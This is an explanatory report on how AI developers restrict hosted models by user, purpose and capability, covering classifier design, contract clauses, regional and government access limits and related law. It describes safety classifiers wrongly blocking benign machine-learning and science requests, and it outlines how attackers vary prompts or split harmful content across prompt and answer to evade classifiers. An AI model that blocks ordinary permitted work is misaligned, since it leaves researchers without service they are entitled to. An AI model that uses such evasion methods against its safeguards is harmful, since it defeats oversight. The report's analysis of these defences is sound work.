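# Restricting frontier AI models by user and by purpose, and what this costs AI research

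## How a developer controls what a hosted model does for each user

Companies that build large AI models mostly sell access to them and keep the models themselves. A customer types into an app, or a program sends a request through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one piece of software calls another. The model runs on the developer's servers, or on those of a cloud partner such as Amazon or Google, which send back only the answer. The developer can therefore impose usage-based restrictions, which are limits that depend on who is asking or what the request is for. When two customers send the same words to the same service, one may get a full answer while the other gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

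Limits of this kind are familiar in biology and cybersecurity, where a capable model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, extended them to work on building large AI models. Machine learning researchers use these models to write code and run experiments, so restricting their use in the field affects researchers' ordinary work.

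### Hosted and open-weight models

Running a trained model means doing arithmetic with its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an app or an API, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider range, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data and code and no limits on use. Customers can also adjust some hosted models through the API without having the weights, and the report lists GPT-5 as one example.

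*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists controls that hosting gives a developer: monitoring, rate limits, detecting odd activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down. The developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads. A developer can update a hosted model's safeguards without users installing anything. On August 6, 2026, for example, Anthropic changed the filter that screens biology questions in its own apps and on its own platform, with its cloud partners to follow, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic has also withdrawn a model and brought it back with an improved filter, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

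The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version too, but nobody has to adopt it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down the old version, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain. Bengio and colleagues add that anyone with the weights can train the safeguards out of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence forbade, as a sign that licences give little protection after release.

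This loss of control attracts many researchers to open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five distinctive properties of these models. Three benefit the user: broad access, easy customisation, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally. The other two are that the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor its use. Users probably can't have the first three in full without the last two. Researchers using an open-weight model can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and no company can change the model halfway through a project. However, they give up some capability. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

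Hosting does not give a developer complete control over a model. Someone could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Other developers can also train their own models on the hosted model's answers.

### How developers train a large language model

A developer first pretrains a large language model on an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No single chip can handle the job, so engineers split it across many processors, sometimes in several data centres, and write software to coordinate them. This is called distributed training, and it is a serious engineering problem for very large models.

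Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as radiology reports or questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Both methods cost far less than pretraining, and university groups use them routinely.

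In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. A student trained only to copy its teacher does not directly advance the state of the art, but it lets others catch up cheaply. Because distillation requires only the teacher's outputs and not its weights, a company that hosts its model still worries about copying.

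### One request, from account to stored log

Suppose a doctoral student asks Claude Fable 5 for help with a data loader, the program that reads training text from storage, cuts it into pieces of equal length and sends them to the processors fast enough that none is idle. Anthropic introduced its limits on AI development with this model, and its documentation describes the checks that such a request goes through.

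Each request comes from an account. Most accounts require only an email address and a means of payment, but the company can ask for more. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify their identity to use "certain capabilities". Individuals show a physical government identity document and may also have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can also close accounts. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reported that the company had blocked several accounts over use that could have supported bioweapons development.

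The student also accepted a contract when opening the account. Anthropic's terms contain a competing-model clause, which forbids customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The clause doesn't block requests. It only lets the company act afterwards, and it restrains honest customers more than dishonest ones. Anthropic makes this point in the system card for Fable 5, the technical document that accompanied the release, where it argues that automated enforcement avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

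The next control is a set of safety classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a restricted task, or when the main model starts to produce a harmful output. They run on every request and, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. A simple question from the student about a data loader could therefore trigger a classifier because of a configuration file elsewhere in the same project.

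A classifier produces a false positive when it flags a permitted request and a false negative when it lets a restricted one through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a false positive from Fable 5's first days, when its writer asked "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model. The same question later got a normal reply. Anthropic expected such errors, and its *Classifier Fallback & Billing* says the company tuned the checks for robustness first, so harmless technical work sometimes sets them off. How many false positives a given setting produces depends on how rare restricted requests are.

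If the classifier doesn't flag the request, Fable 5 writes the data loader. The model might still refuse, because developers also train models to decline certain requests, but that is a separate safeguard built into the weights. If the classifier flags the request, the outcome depends on how the student is accessing the model. In the Claude apps, the request goes automatically to a model from the less capable Opus line. The app notifies the student of the switch, and the conversation stays on Opus until the student changes it back.

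When a model refuses a request on the API, the request doesn't go to another model unless the student has set up an automatic retry. The student's program receives an ordinary response that has a stop reason of "refusal" and a category, in this case "frontier_llm", instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains this category as help with developing competing AI models and adds that benign machine learning work can trigger it too. Anthropic charges for the refused attempt even if the refusal came before any output, and says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

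A developer can also intervene after an answer has begun. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that check the text as it is generated and can stop it partway. A student who asked for the data loader in innocent terms might therefore receive forty lines of code before the answer stops. If retries are set up on a streaming connection, the weaker model continues from the partial text, and the response records where the model changed.

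The last control applies after the user has finished with the model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, including those of business customers who had previously paid for a service that stored nothing. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse can't be detected from a single request. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets through, a pattern that is recognisable only when the requests are viewed together. Staff can read the stored text only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. The system deletes the text after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires it to be kept. Anthropic has since announced a less strict arrangement, in which eligible businesses will store the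 data on their own servers or with a cloud provider.

The retention page gives espionage and extortion as its examples and does not mention AI development, but the same logic would apply. A developer could infer almost nothing about a user from one request for a data loader, but a good deal more from a month of requests for data loaders, cluster schedulers and recovery from failed chips.

### The user, the purpose and the ability

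These checkpoints serve restrictions that rest on three different grounds, and arguments about the restrictions often go astray because people mix them up.

A restriction by user depends on who sent the request. For example, Anthropic (2026) explains in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the two share the same weights. The general public gets Fable 5, with its extra safeguards, and a small number of vetted partners get Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted. A security engineer at one of those partners can therefore get help from Mythos 5 that Fable 5's classifiers would block. A developer can also use less definite evidence about users than a partner list. Anthropic says that for its Opus models it is factoring in "a range of account trust signals" as it works to block fewer legitimate requests, but it does not specify the signals.

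A restriction by purpose depends on what the work is for. The competing-model clause is the hardest such restriction to enforce from the text of a request, because the purpose depends on what the user plans to do. Our student's data loader might feed a small model on a single graphics card for a thesis chapter. Almost the same code, made robust enough for ten thousand chips, would belong in a pretraining pipeline, which the system card lists as a target of the classifiers. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) reports a similar, real complaint from a doctoral student in Hong Kong, who says Anthropic moved him to a weaker model after he automated the preparation of training data. Anthropic has not confirmed his account.

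AI development is on this list beside weapons and hacking because Anthropic feared that Claude would speed up other developers, who might then build systems as risky as Anthropic's without comparable safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original wording, which starts from "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic said it was still uncertain how severe this danger was.

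A restriction by ability depends on what the model could contribute, so the same user with the same purpose can get different outcomes from different models. Anthropic runs its classifiers for frontier LLM development, its name for the restricted AI work, on Opus 5.5 but not on the older and weaker Opus 5. Similarly, Opus 5 answers life sciences questions that Fable 5 would pass down to it, because Anthropic judges Opus 5 less able to carry out the long research tasks that Anthropic is concerned about.

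This explains why it makes sense to the company to pass a flagged request to a weaker model, even though refusing might look safer. A weaker model can answer if the danger lies in what the strongest model adds rather than in the subject itself. A student who picks Opus 5 from the menu at the start can ask for the data loader without a frontier LLM classifier screening the request. The competing-model clause still applies, since it covers every Claude model.

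## Rules on who may use a model and for what

A developer's contract terms determine who may become a customer and which requests customers may send, before a classifier screens any request. In June 2026, the US government began taking part in decisions about who may become a customer.

### What the competing-model clauses forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses and API users. Customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", or help anyone else to do so. A company that trains no models could therefore breach the terms by using Claude to write a rival coding assistant.

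The contract doesn't define "competing", which is awkward for a general-purpose model. Claude writes code, drafts legal documents and analyses spreadsheets, and much commercial software does at least one of these things. Taken literally, the clause could cover many of Anthropic's own customers. Anthropic evidently doesn't apply it that way, since it has long sold Claude to companies that make coding tools, but those companies depend on Anthropic's restraint rather than on the wording of the contract.

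The consumer terms that took effect on October 8, 2025 are worded even more loosely. They forbid individuals to develop products or services that compete with Anthropic's, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The quoted phrase doesn't specify that the algorithms or models must be competing ones, so it can be read in two ways. If training any model counts as competition, a student who uses a personal subscription to help fit a small image classifier breaks the terms. If the phrase only gives examples of competing products, the student does not. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would forbid a lot of ordinary coursework.

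In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI forbids business customers to use output from its models to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. A shorter ban of the same kind applies to consumers. These clauses are narrower than Anthropic's in one way, because they cover competing models but not other competing products. But output includes code, so a rival that has GPT repair its training software probably breaches the clause, just as it would by training on GPT's answers.

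Google's clause was once the broadest of the three. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited using its services "to develop machine learning models or related technology", which would have covered almost everything a machine learning student does. By April 2025, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited only developing models that compete with the services, and gave the Gemini API and Google AI Studio as examples of those services. Google doesn't define competition either, but given these examples, few people would think that a university's small experimental model competes.

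### Research under these clauses

None of these clauses exempts academic, open-source or safety research as such. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) came closest, letting customers use output to develop models intended mainly to categorise, classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute those models or sell them to third parties. This exception depended on the type of model, not on who built it, so a political scientist or an advertising firm could have GPT label ten thousand speeches by topic and train a small classifier on the labels. However, the political scientist could not then publish the classifier for others to download, as many journals and funders would want. The 2025 agreement also allows for "a Permitted Exception".

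A second Anthropic rule is stricter for this kind of work. The *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who uses Claude, prohibits using outputs to train an AI model without prior authorisation. It gives distillation as an example, but the ban applies whether or not the new model would compete with Claude. The political scientist would therefore need Anthropic's permission to train a speech classifier on Claude's outputs, even though the classifier would not be a competitor. The policy expressly permits security research on systems that the user owns or has authority to test, but Anthropic has not written a comparable exception for machine learning research.

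The three companies' terms give different results for ordinary projects:

| Project | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a private topic classifier on labels from the model | Needs authorisation | Covered by the 2023 exception | Allowed unless the classifier competes |
| Fine-tune a small chat model on the model's answers | Needs authorisation | Forbidden if the chat model competes | Forbidden if the chat model competes |
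| Have the model write training code for a thesis | Forbidden if the thesis model competes | Forbidden if the thesis model competes | Forbidden if the thesis model competes |

These clauses may still apply to a model that is given away. A free open-weight model can draw customers away from a paid service, and none of the clauses depends on whether the developer charges. An academic group that releases a strong chat model has a weaker case that it complies than one that trains the same model and keeps it in the laboratory.

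The training rules are unlikely to affect a safety researcher who only questions Claude to see when it deceives people, because that isn't developing a model. But safety researchers also train small models to have a deliberate flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to study it under controlled conditions. If they use Claude's answers as training examples, they need authorisation like everyone else.

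Schools get no relief. Anthropic's *K12 terms* contain the same competing-model clause as the commercial contract.

### What a developer can do about a breach

Anthropic can suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of the customer's users has broken the competing-model clause. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for lost data, lost profits or any other consequence. A research team that missed a conference deadline because of a suspension would have no claim under the contract.

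Either side can end Anthropic's agreement without proving a breach, though Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Anthropic can also change the terms on 30 days' notice. A year-long project that depends on Claude therefore has about a month of contractual security. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave business customers somewhat more security, because it allowed termination only for insolvency or for a material breach that the other side failed to fix within 30 days. OpenAI could still suspend a customer for any violation.

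Under OpenAI's agreement, neither party is normally liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaks the use restrictions, including the one on competing models, can be liable for them. Liability is still capped at twelve months of payments unless the conduct amounts to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. For a university laboratory that spends a few thousand dollars a year, losing access would usually do more harm than paying damages.

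### Customers that lost access

The best-known cutoffs have involved companies with ties to a rival developer. In June 2025 Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, said Anthropic had ended most of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News organisations were reporting at the time that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also cited a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

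Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Wired reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the release of GPT-5, and called this a violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic then said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

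The competing-model clause has no exception like that last concession. Anthropic used its discretion to distinguish testing Claude from using it to build a competitor, and let even its largest rival do the testing. A small safety group can hope for the same treatment but has no right to it.

OpenAI took a similar step on August 28, 2026, when it announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, another maker of coding tools, after SpaceX bought the company. It proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. SpaceX also owns the developer of the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's, so the purchase made Cursor a competitor's subsidiary without immediately changing its product.

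### Exclusion by place and ownership

Anthropic restricts access to Claude by ownership as well as location. It had long prohibited use in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, but companies based there could buy access through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

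Anthropic gave two reasons for the rule. Governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, which Anthropic believes makes a foreign subsidiary as risky as its parent. It also feared that such companies would use Claude to advance their own AI development, including through distillation. The second reason resembles the one for its later limits on machine learning work, but here Anthropic uses a customer's ownership as a proxy for its purpose. Ownership is easier to check but a crude guide to purpose, since the rule excludes a Chinese-owned translation agency but not an American start-up that copies Claude's answers.

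An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). This is some evidence that commercial advantage was not the only motive, although a company may also accept lost sales now to avoid a stronger competitor later.

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of its regional policy, in force from November 12. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), nobody may use Claude from inside an unsupported region. An organisation is also excluded if it is registered or headquartered in such a region, or if people or organisations there control it or own a majority of it. The new version is more explicit than the 2025 announcement that ownership by individuals counts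 as well as ownership by companies. Because control is a separate test from majority ownership, a company could be excluded if a minority shareholder in an unsupported region has the power to direct it.

Russian media presented this as a new ban. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) reported that the exclusion applies to an organisation's employees wherever they are, and that it covers the Claude apps, the API, cloud partners and resellers. It lists China, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela among the other unsupported countries. The-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) corrected the emphasis, reporting that Anthropic describes the document as a clarification of the 2025 rules and that Russian citizenship alone does not exclude anyone. This is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 announcement, which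 already covered foreign subsidiaries.

A researcher's access depends more on their employer than on their nationality. A Russian doctoral student who lives in Berlin and works for a German university may use Claude. A colleague visiting Berlin from a university in Moscow may not use it for that university's work, even if the two are writing the same paper.

Customers have to enforce the policy too. Anthropic's usage policy forbids users from giving others access in breach of the regional rules, and it requires business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use. A laboratory that shares a Claude account with an excluded partner institution risks losing its own access.

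### Services that pass requests along

A developer can enforce rules about users only as far as it knows who they are. Many people reach models through an intermediary, often called a model router or AI gateway, which offers models from several companies through one API and forwards each request. The developer may then see only the intermediary's account, not the thousands of people using it.

OpenAI announced on October 21, 2026 that, starting November 20, companies would need its review and approval to let their customers send their own requests directly to GPT. A company that uses GPT to power a feature in its own app doesn't need approval for that, though the rest of OpenAI's policies still apply (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, 2026).

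Approved intermediaries must maintain safeguards in line with OpenAI's, investigate suspected violations and act on them, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business site. They must also coordinate enforcement so that a user banned by one service cannot move to another. OpenAI argues that an intermediary can't remove the safeguards trained into a model but can easily leave out the monitoring and the people around it.

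Huxiu also sees a commercial motive. Some resellers buy access through pools of cheap accounts and sell it at 5 to 30 percent of the official price, which takes sales from OpenAI. The article's main example is b.ai, a service founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun that gained more than two million users with anonymous payment and blockchain logins. Because b.ai doesn't know who its users are, it can hardly investigate them, so it must either change its business or give up GPT. The safety and commercial explanations are compatible, since the same account pools that undercut OpenAI's prices also hide who uses its models.

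Huxiu cites an audit in which resellers' APIs performed up to 47.21 percent worse than the official one and failed 45.83 percent of fingerprint tests, which check whether a service runs the model it advertises. A study that compares models through a cheap reseller may therefore not be testing the models it names. Approval could make these services more reliable, but it would also end anonymous access, which matters to researchers who don't want a developer to know they are studying its models.

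Anthropic has a similar rule, which prohibits reselling or proxying Claude through unauthorised means, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

All of these rules came from the companies themselves, but on June 12, 2026 the US government imposed a stricter one. The Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Nairametrics' *White House asks OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 access* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials feared what the models could do in cyberattacks.

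US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. Because of this rule, companies that make semiconductors or aircraft parts regularly check engineers' nationality before showing them certain designs.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. A hosted service that sells to the public can't easily restrict access by nationality the way an aircraft manufacturer does. The email address and payment details behind most Claude accounts don't reveal citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States and shut out Americans travelling abroad. To keep the models running for US citizens alone, Anthropic would first have had to verify the nationality of every user, including employees of business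 customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the order as essentially forcing the models off the market.

Under its contract with customers, Anthropic may suspend a service, or terminate the agreement immediately, when it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing the service. It accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, so customers bear them.

When both models returned with the improved filter that Infosecurity Magazine described, a restriction by purpose had replaced the government's restriction by user. The filter was meant to stop the uses that had worried officials, whoever attempted them. Researchers without US citizenship, who could not have satisfied the government's restriction, can work under the new one as long as the filter doesn't misclassify their work as an attack.

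### Government approval of GPT-5.6 customers

Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold (2026) reported this in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, citing an unnamed source, and OpenAI then publicly confirmed the limited release. Both OpenAI and the administration considered the model comparable to Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

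OpenAI complied but objected, arguing that such a process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and people who defend computer systems. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had lifted the limits. A White House official disputed that description, telling Axios that the government had not given OpenAI clearance because none was necessary.

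Both accounts can be true. In June, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and officials had not yet worked out how the reviews would run, so OpenAI may have had no legal duty to wait. But the Commerce Department had just driven a competitor's models off the market, which would have given OpenAI good reason to treat a request as binding.

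The Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic, while the White House made the request to OpenAI. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that supports AI safety, told CNN that the government may properly recall dangerous products, including AI models, but called its handling of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Customers left off the list for GPT-5.6 had no published test to meet, whereas a customer whom Anthropic suspends can at least look up the relevant clause.

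### Competition law

Customers who think a developer has excluded them unfairly would have a difficult case under US competition law. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a private business may generally choose its customers, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main statute against monopolies, applies only to a company that has monopoly power or a dangerous probability of getting it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models of broadly similar strength, so an excluded customer would struggle to show that any one of them holds that power.

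Even a monopolist may usually refuse to help a rival. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years profitably offered a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the joint ticket and refused to sell tickets to its rival even at full retail price. The Supreme Court found it liable because giving up easy profits made sense only as a way to damage the competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of the law.

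The cutoffs of Windsurf and Cursor resemble Aspen in one respect: the developer chose to end an existing paid relationship with each customer. A laboratory that never had access would have a weaker case. Developers could also argue that they refused for other reasons, such as scarce computing capacity or the risk of misuse, and a court would have to decide whether those reasons were genuine.

The legal position would change if developers acted together, because an agreement among competitors to refuse a group of customers falls under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which does not require monopoly power. The three companies' competing-model clauses are similar, but this is not evidence of such an agreement, because companies often copy each other's contracts. Developers who wanted to set common limits on AI research for safety reasons would still need to be careful how they did it.

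European law gives an excluded customer somewhat stronger grounds to challenge a refusal. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home delivery network. The Court of Justice set a demanding test: access must be indispensable, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, and the refusal must have no objective justification. A researcher who can switch to another company's model would fail the first condition.

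The Court relaxed this test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make Android Auto work with an electric-car charging app from the Italian company Enel. The Court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company developed its platform for other companies to use. A model API seems to fit that description, since its purpose is to let outsiders build on the model. The largest obstacle for a customer would still be proving dominance.

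The Court also accepted that a dominant company may refuse access that would endanger the security or integrity of the platform. A developer could readily use that argument to defend limits on hacking, but it fits the limits on AI development less well. Anthropic fears that other developers will build dangerous systems of their own, and those systems would not threaten Claude's servers. A court would have to decide whether a dominant company may withhold help from a competitor because the competitor's future product might endanger the public. It would probably be suspicious, because a dominant company could make that claim about almost any rival.

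Competing-model clauses don't forbid a customer to compete, which counts in their favour under both systems. A company may train a rival to Claude and buy Claude for its accounts department, as long as it keeps the two activities separate.

### Undisclosed limits and deception law

A developer that restricts its model secretly faces different legal risks from one that does so openly. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices by companies of any size. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

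Suppose a developer secretly and deliberately gave worse answers to requests about AI training. A researcher who paid for the strongest model because of its strength would have a good argument that the failure to disclose this was material. The researcher might also publish false conclusions about what the model can do. The developer could answer that it had disclosed the practice in general terms, for instance in a system card. Whether that was enough would depend on the audience, because the Commission judges a practice aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view. Machine learning researchers are more likely than most people to read a system card, but a general warning would not tell them which of their answers the developer had weakened.

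Individuals can't sue under the federal act, but California's unfair competition law allows private claims, and California law governs Anthropic's contracts with business customers outside Europe. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers misleading omissions, but it protects only consumers, so it would help a student with a personal subscription more than a university with a business account.

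OpenAI promised in its 2025 agreement that its services would conform in all material respects to their documentation, and that it would notify customers of an update that materially reduced what the services could do. Secretly weakened answers would be hard to reconcile with those promises. Anthropic provides Claude "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or complete, so its customers have to rely more on the general law.

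No court or competition authority seems to have ruled yet on whether a developer may restrict an AI model in any of these ways. Both companies' business contracts send most disputes to binding arbitration, and an arbitrator's decision is usually private and sets no precedent. A regulator, or a rival with enough money for a competition case, is therefore more likely to bring about a public ruling than a researcher who has lost an account.

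## How classifiers decide which requests to block

A blocking classifier has to judge each request while the customer waits for an answer. Anthropic's researchers have published two papers on how they build such systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs far less compute to run.

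Both teams worked on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the model's classifiers as an extension of the company's earlier ones, with broader coverage. The papers are therefore a good guide to the general method, though Anthropic may have changed the details for newer subjects such as AI development.

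### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that divides a subject into permitted and restricted categories. Their example for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but restricts acquiring or purifying certain chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted categories were essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would probably block harmless chemistry too.

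The researchers next turn the rules into labelled examples. A language model writes requests that belong in each category and then answers them. The researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be useful but not trained to decline harmful requests, because an ordinary model would refuse to write many of the examples. They translate and paraphrase the results, and rewrite some of them using known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get it past a safeguard. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add a pool of harmless questions and answers from contractors.

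Developers then fine-tune a language model on the examples until it can separate restricted content from permitted content. The classifier learns only which texts are restricted and which are permitted, so a vague rule or an unrepresentative set of examples will cause it to misclassify requests later. Developers can change what is restricted without starting again by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifier, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026.

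### What the classifier reads

In the 2025 system, an input classifier read the whole prompt. An output classifier read the answer as the main model produced it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After every token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a set level. Checking the answer during generation, rather than at the end, meant users could still watch it appear word by word.

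Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their classifiers by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. They invited 405 people, and participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This version also refused far more ordinary requests than later ones did.

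The team then built a more practical version. In automated tests, it refused over 95 percent of attacks left out of its training, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing.

When one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, an attacker could make each text look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They paid people to attack both designs. Attackers got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions 13 times in 695,000 attempts against the old design, and twice in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The failure rate fell by about half, although an estimate from two failures is rough, but the exchange classifier cost 50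 percent more to run.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so running a second language model over all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first check can be oversensitive without inconveniencing users, because it doesn't block requests itself.

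In their final system the cheap check is a linear probe. As the main model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written so far. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x stands for the activations, w for the weights, b for a learned constant and σ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues that uses Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion.

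A probe that reacted to single words would raise many false alarms, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also adjust the training so that the probe can treat the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless. Otherwise it would learn to raise its score for any opening that a harmful answer might share with a harmless one.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them works better than using the classifier alone because they tend to make different mistakes. For example, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

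The team tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in a "shadow deployment" that recorded what the system would have blocked. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second check, which cleared about 99 percent of those exchanges, so the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of the traffic.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Serious failures per million attack attempts | Share of real requests refused |
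|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system needs far less computation than the older design, but the drop in refusals is easy to overstate. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. Their own version of the older design, however, refused only 0.073 percent of requests, so on that comparison refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two designs that came just before it.

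### The threshold and the safety margin

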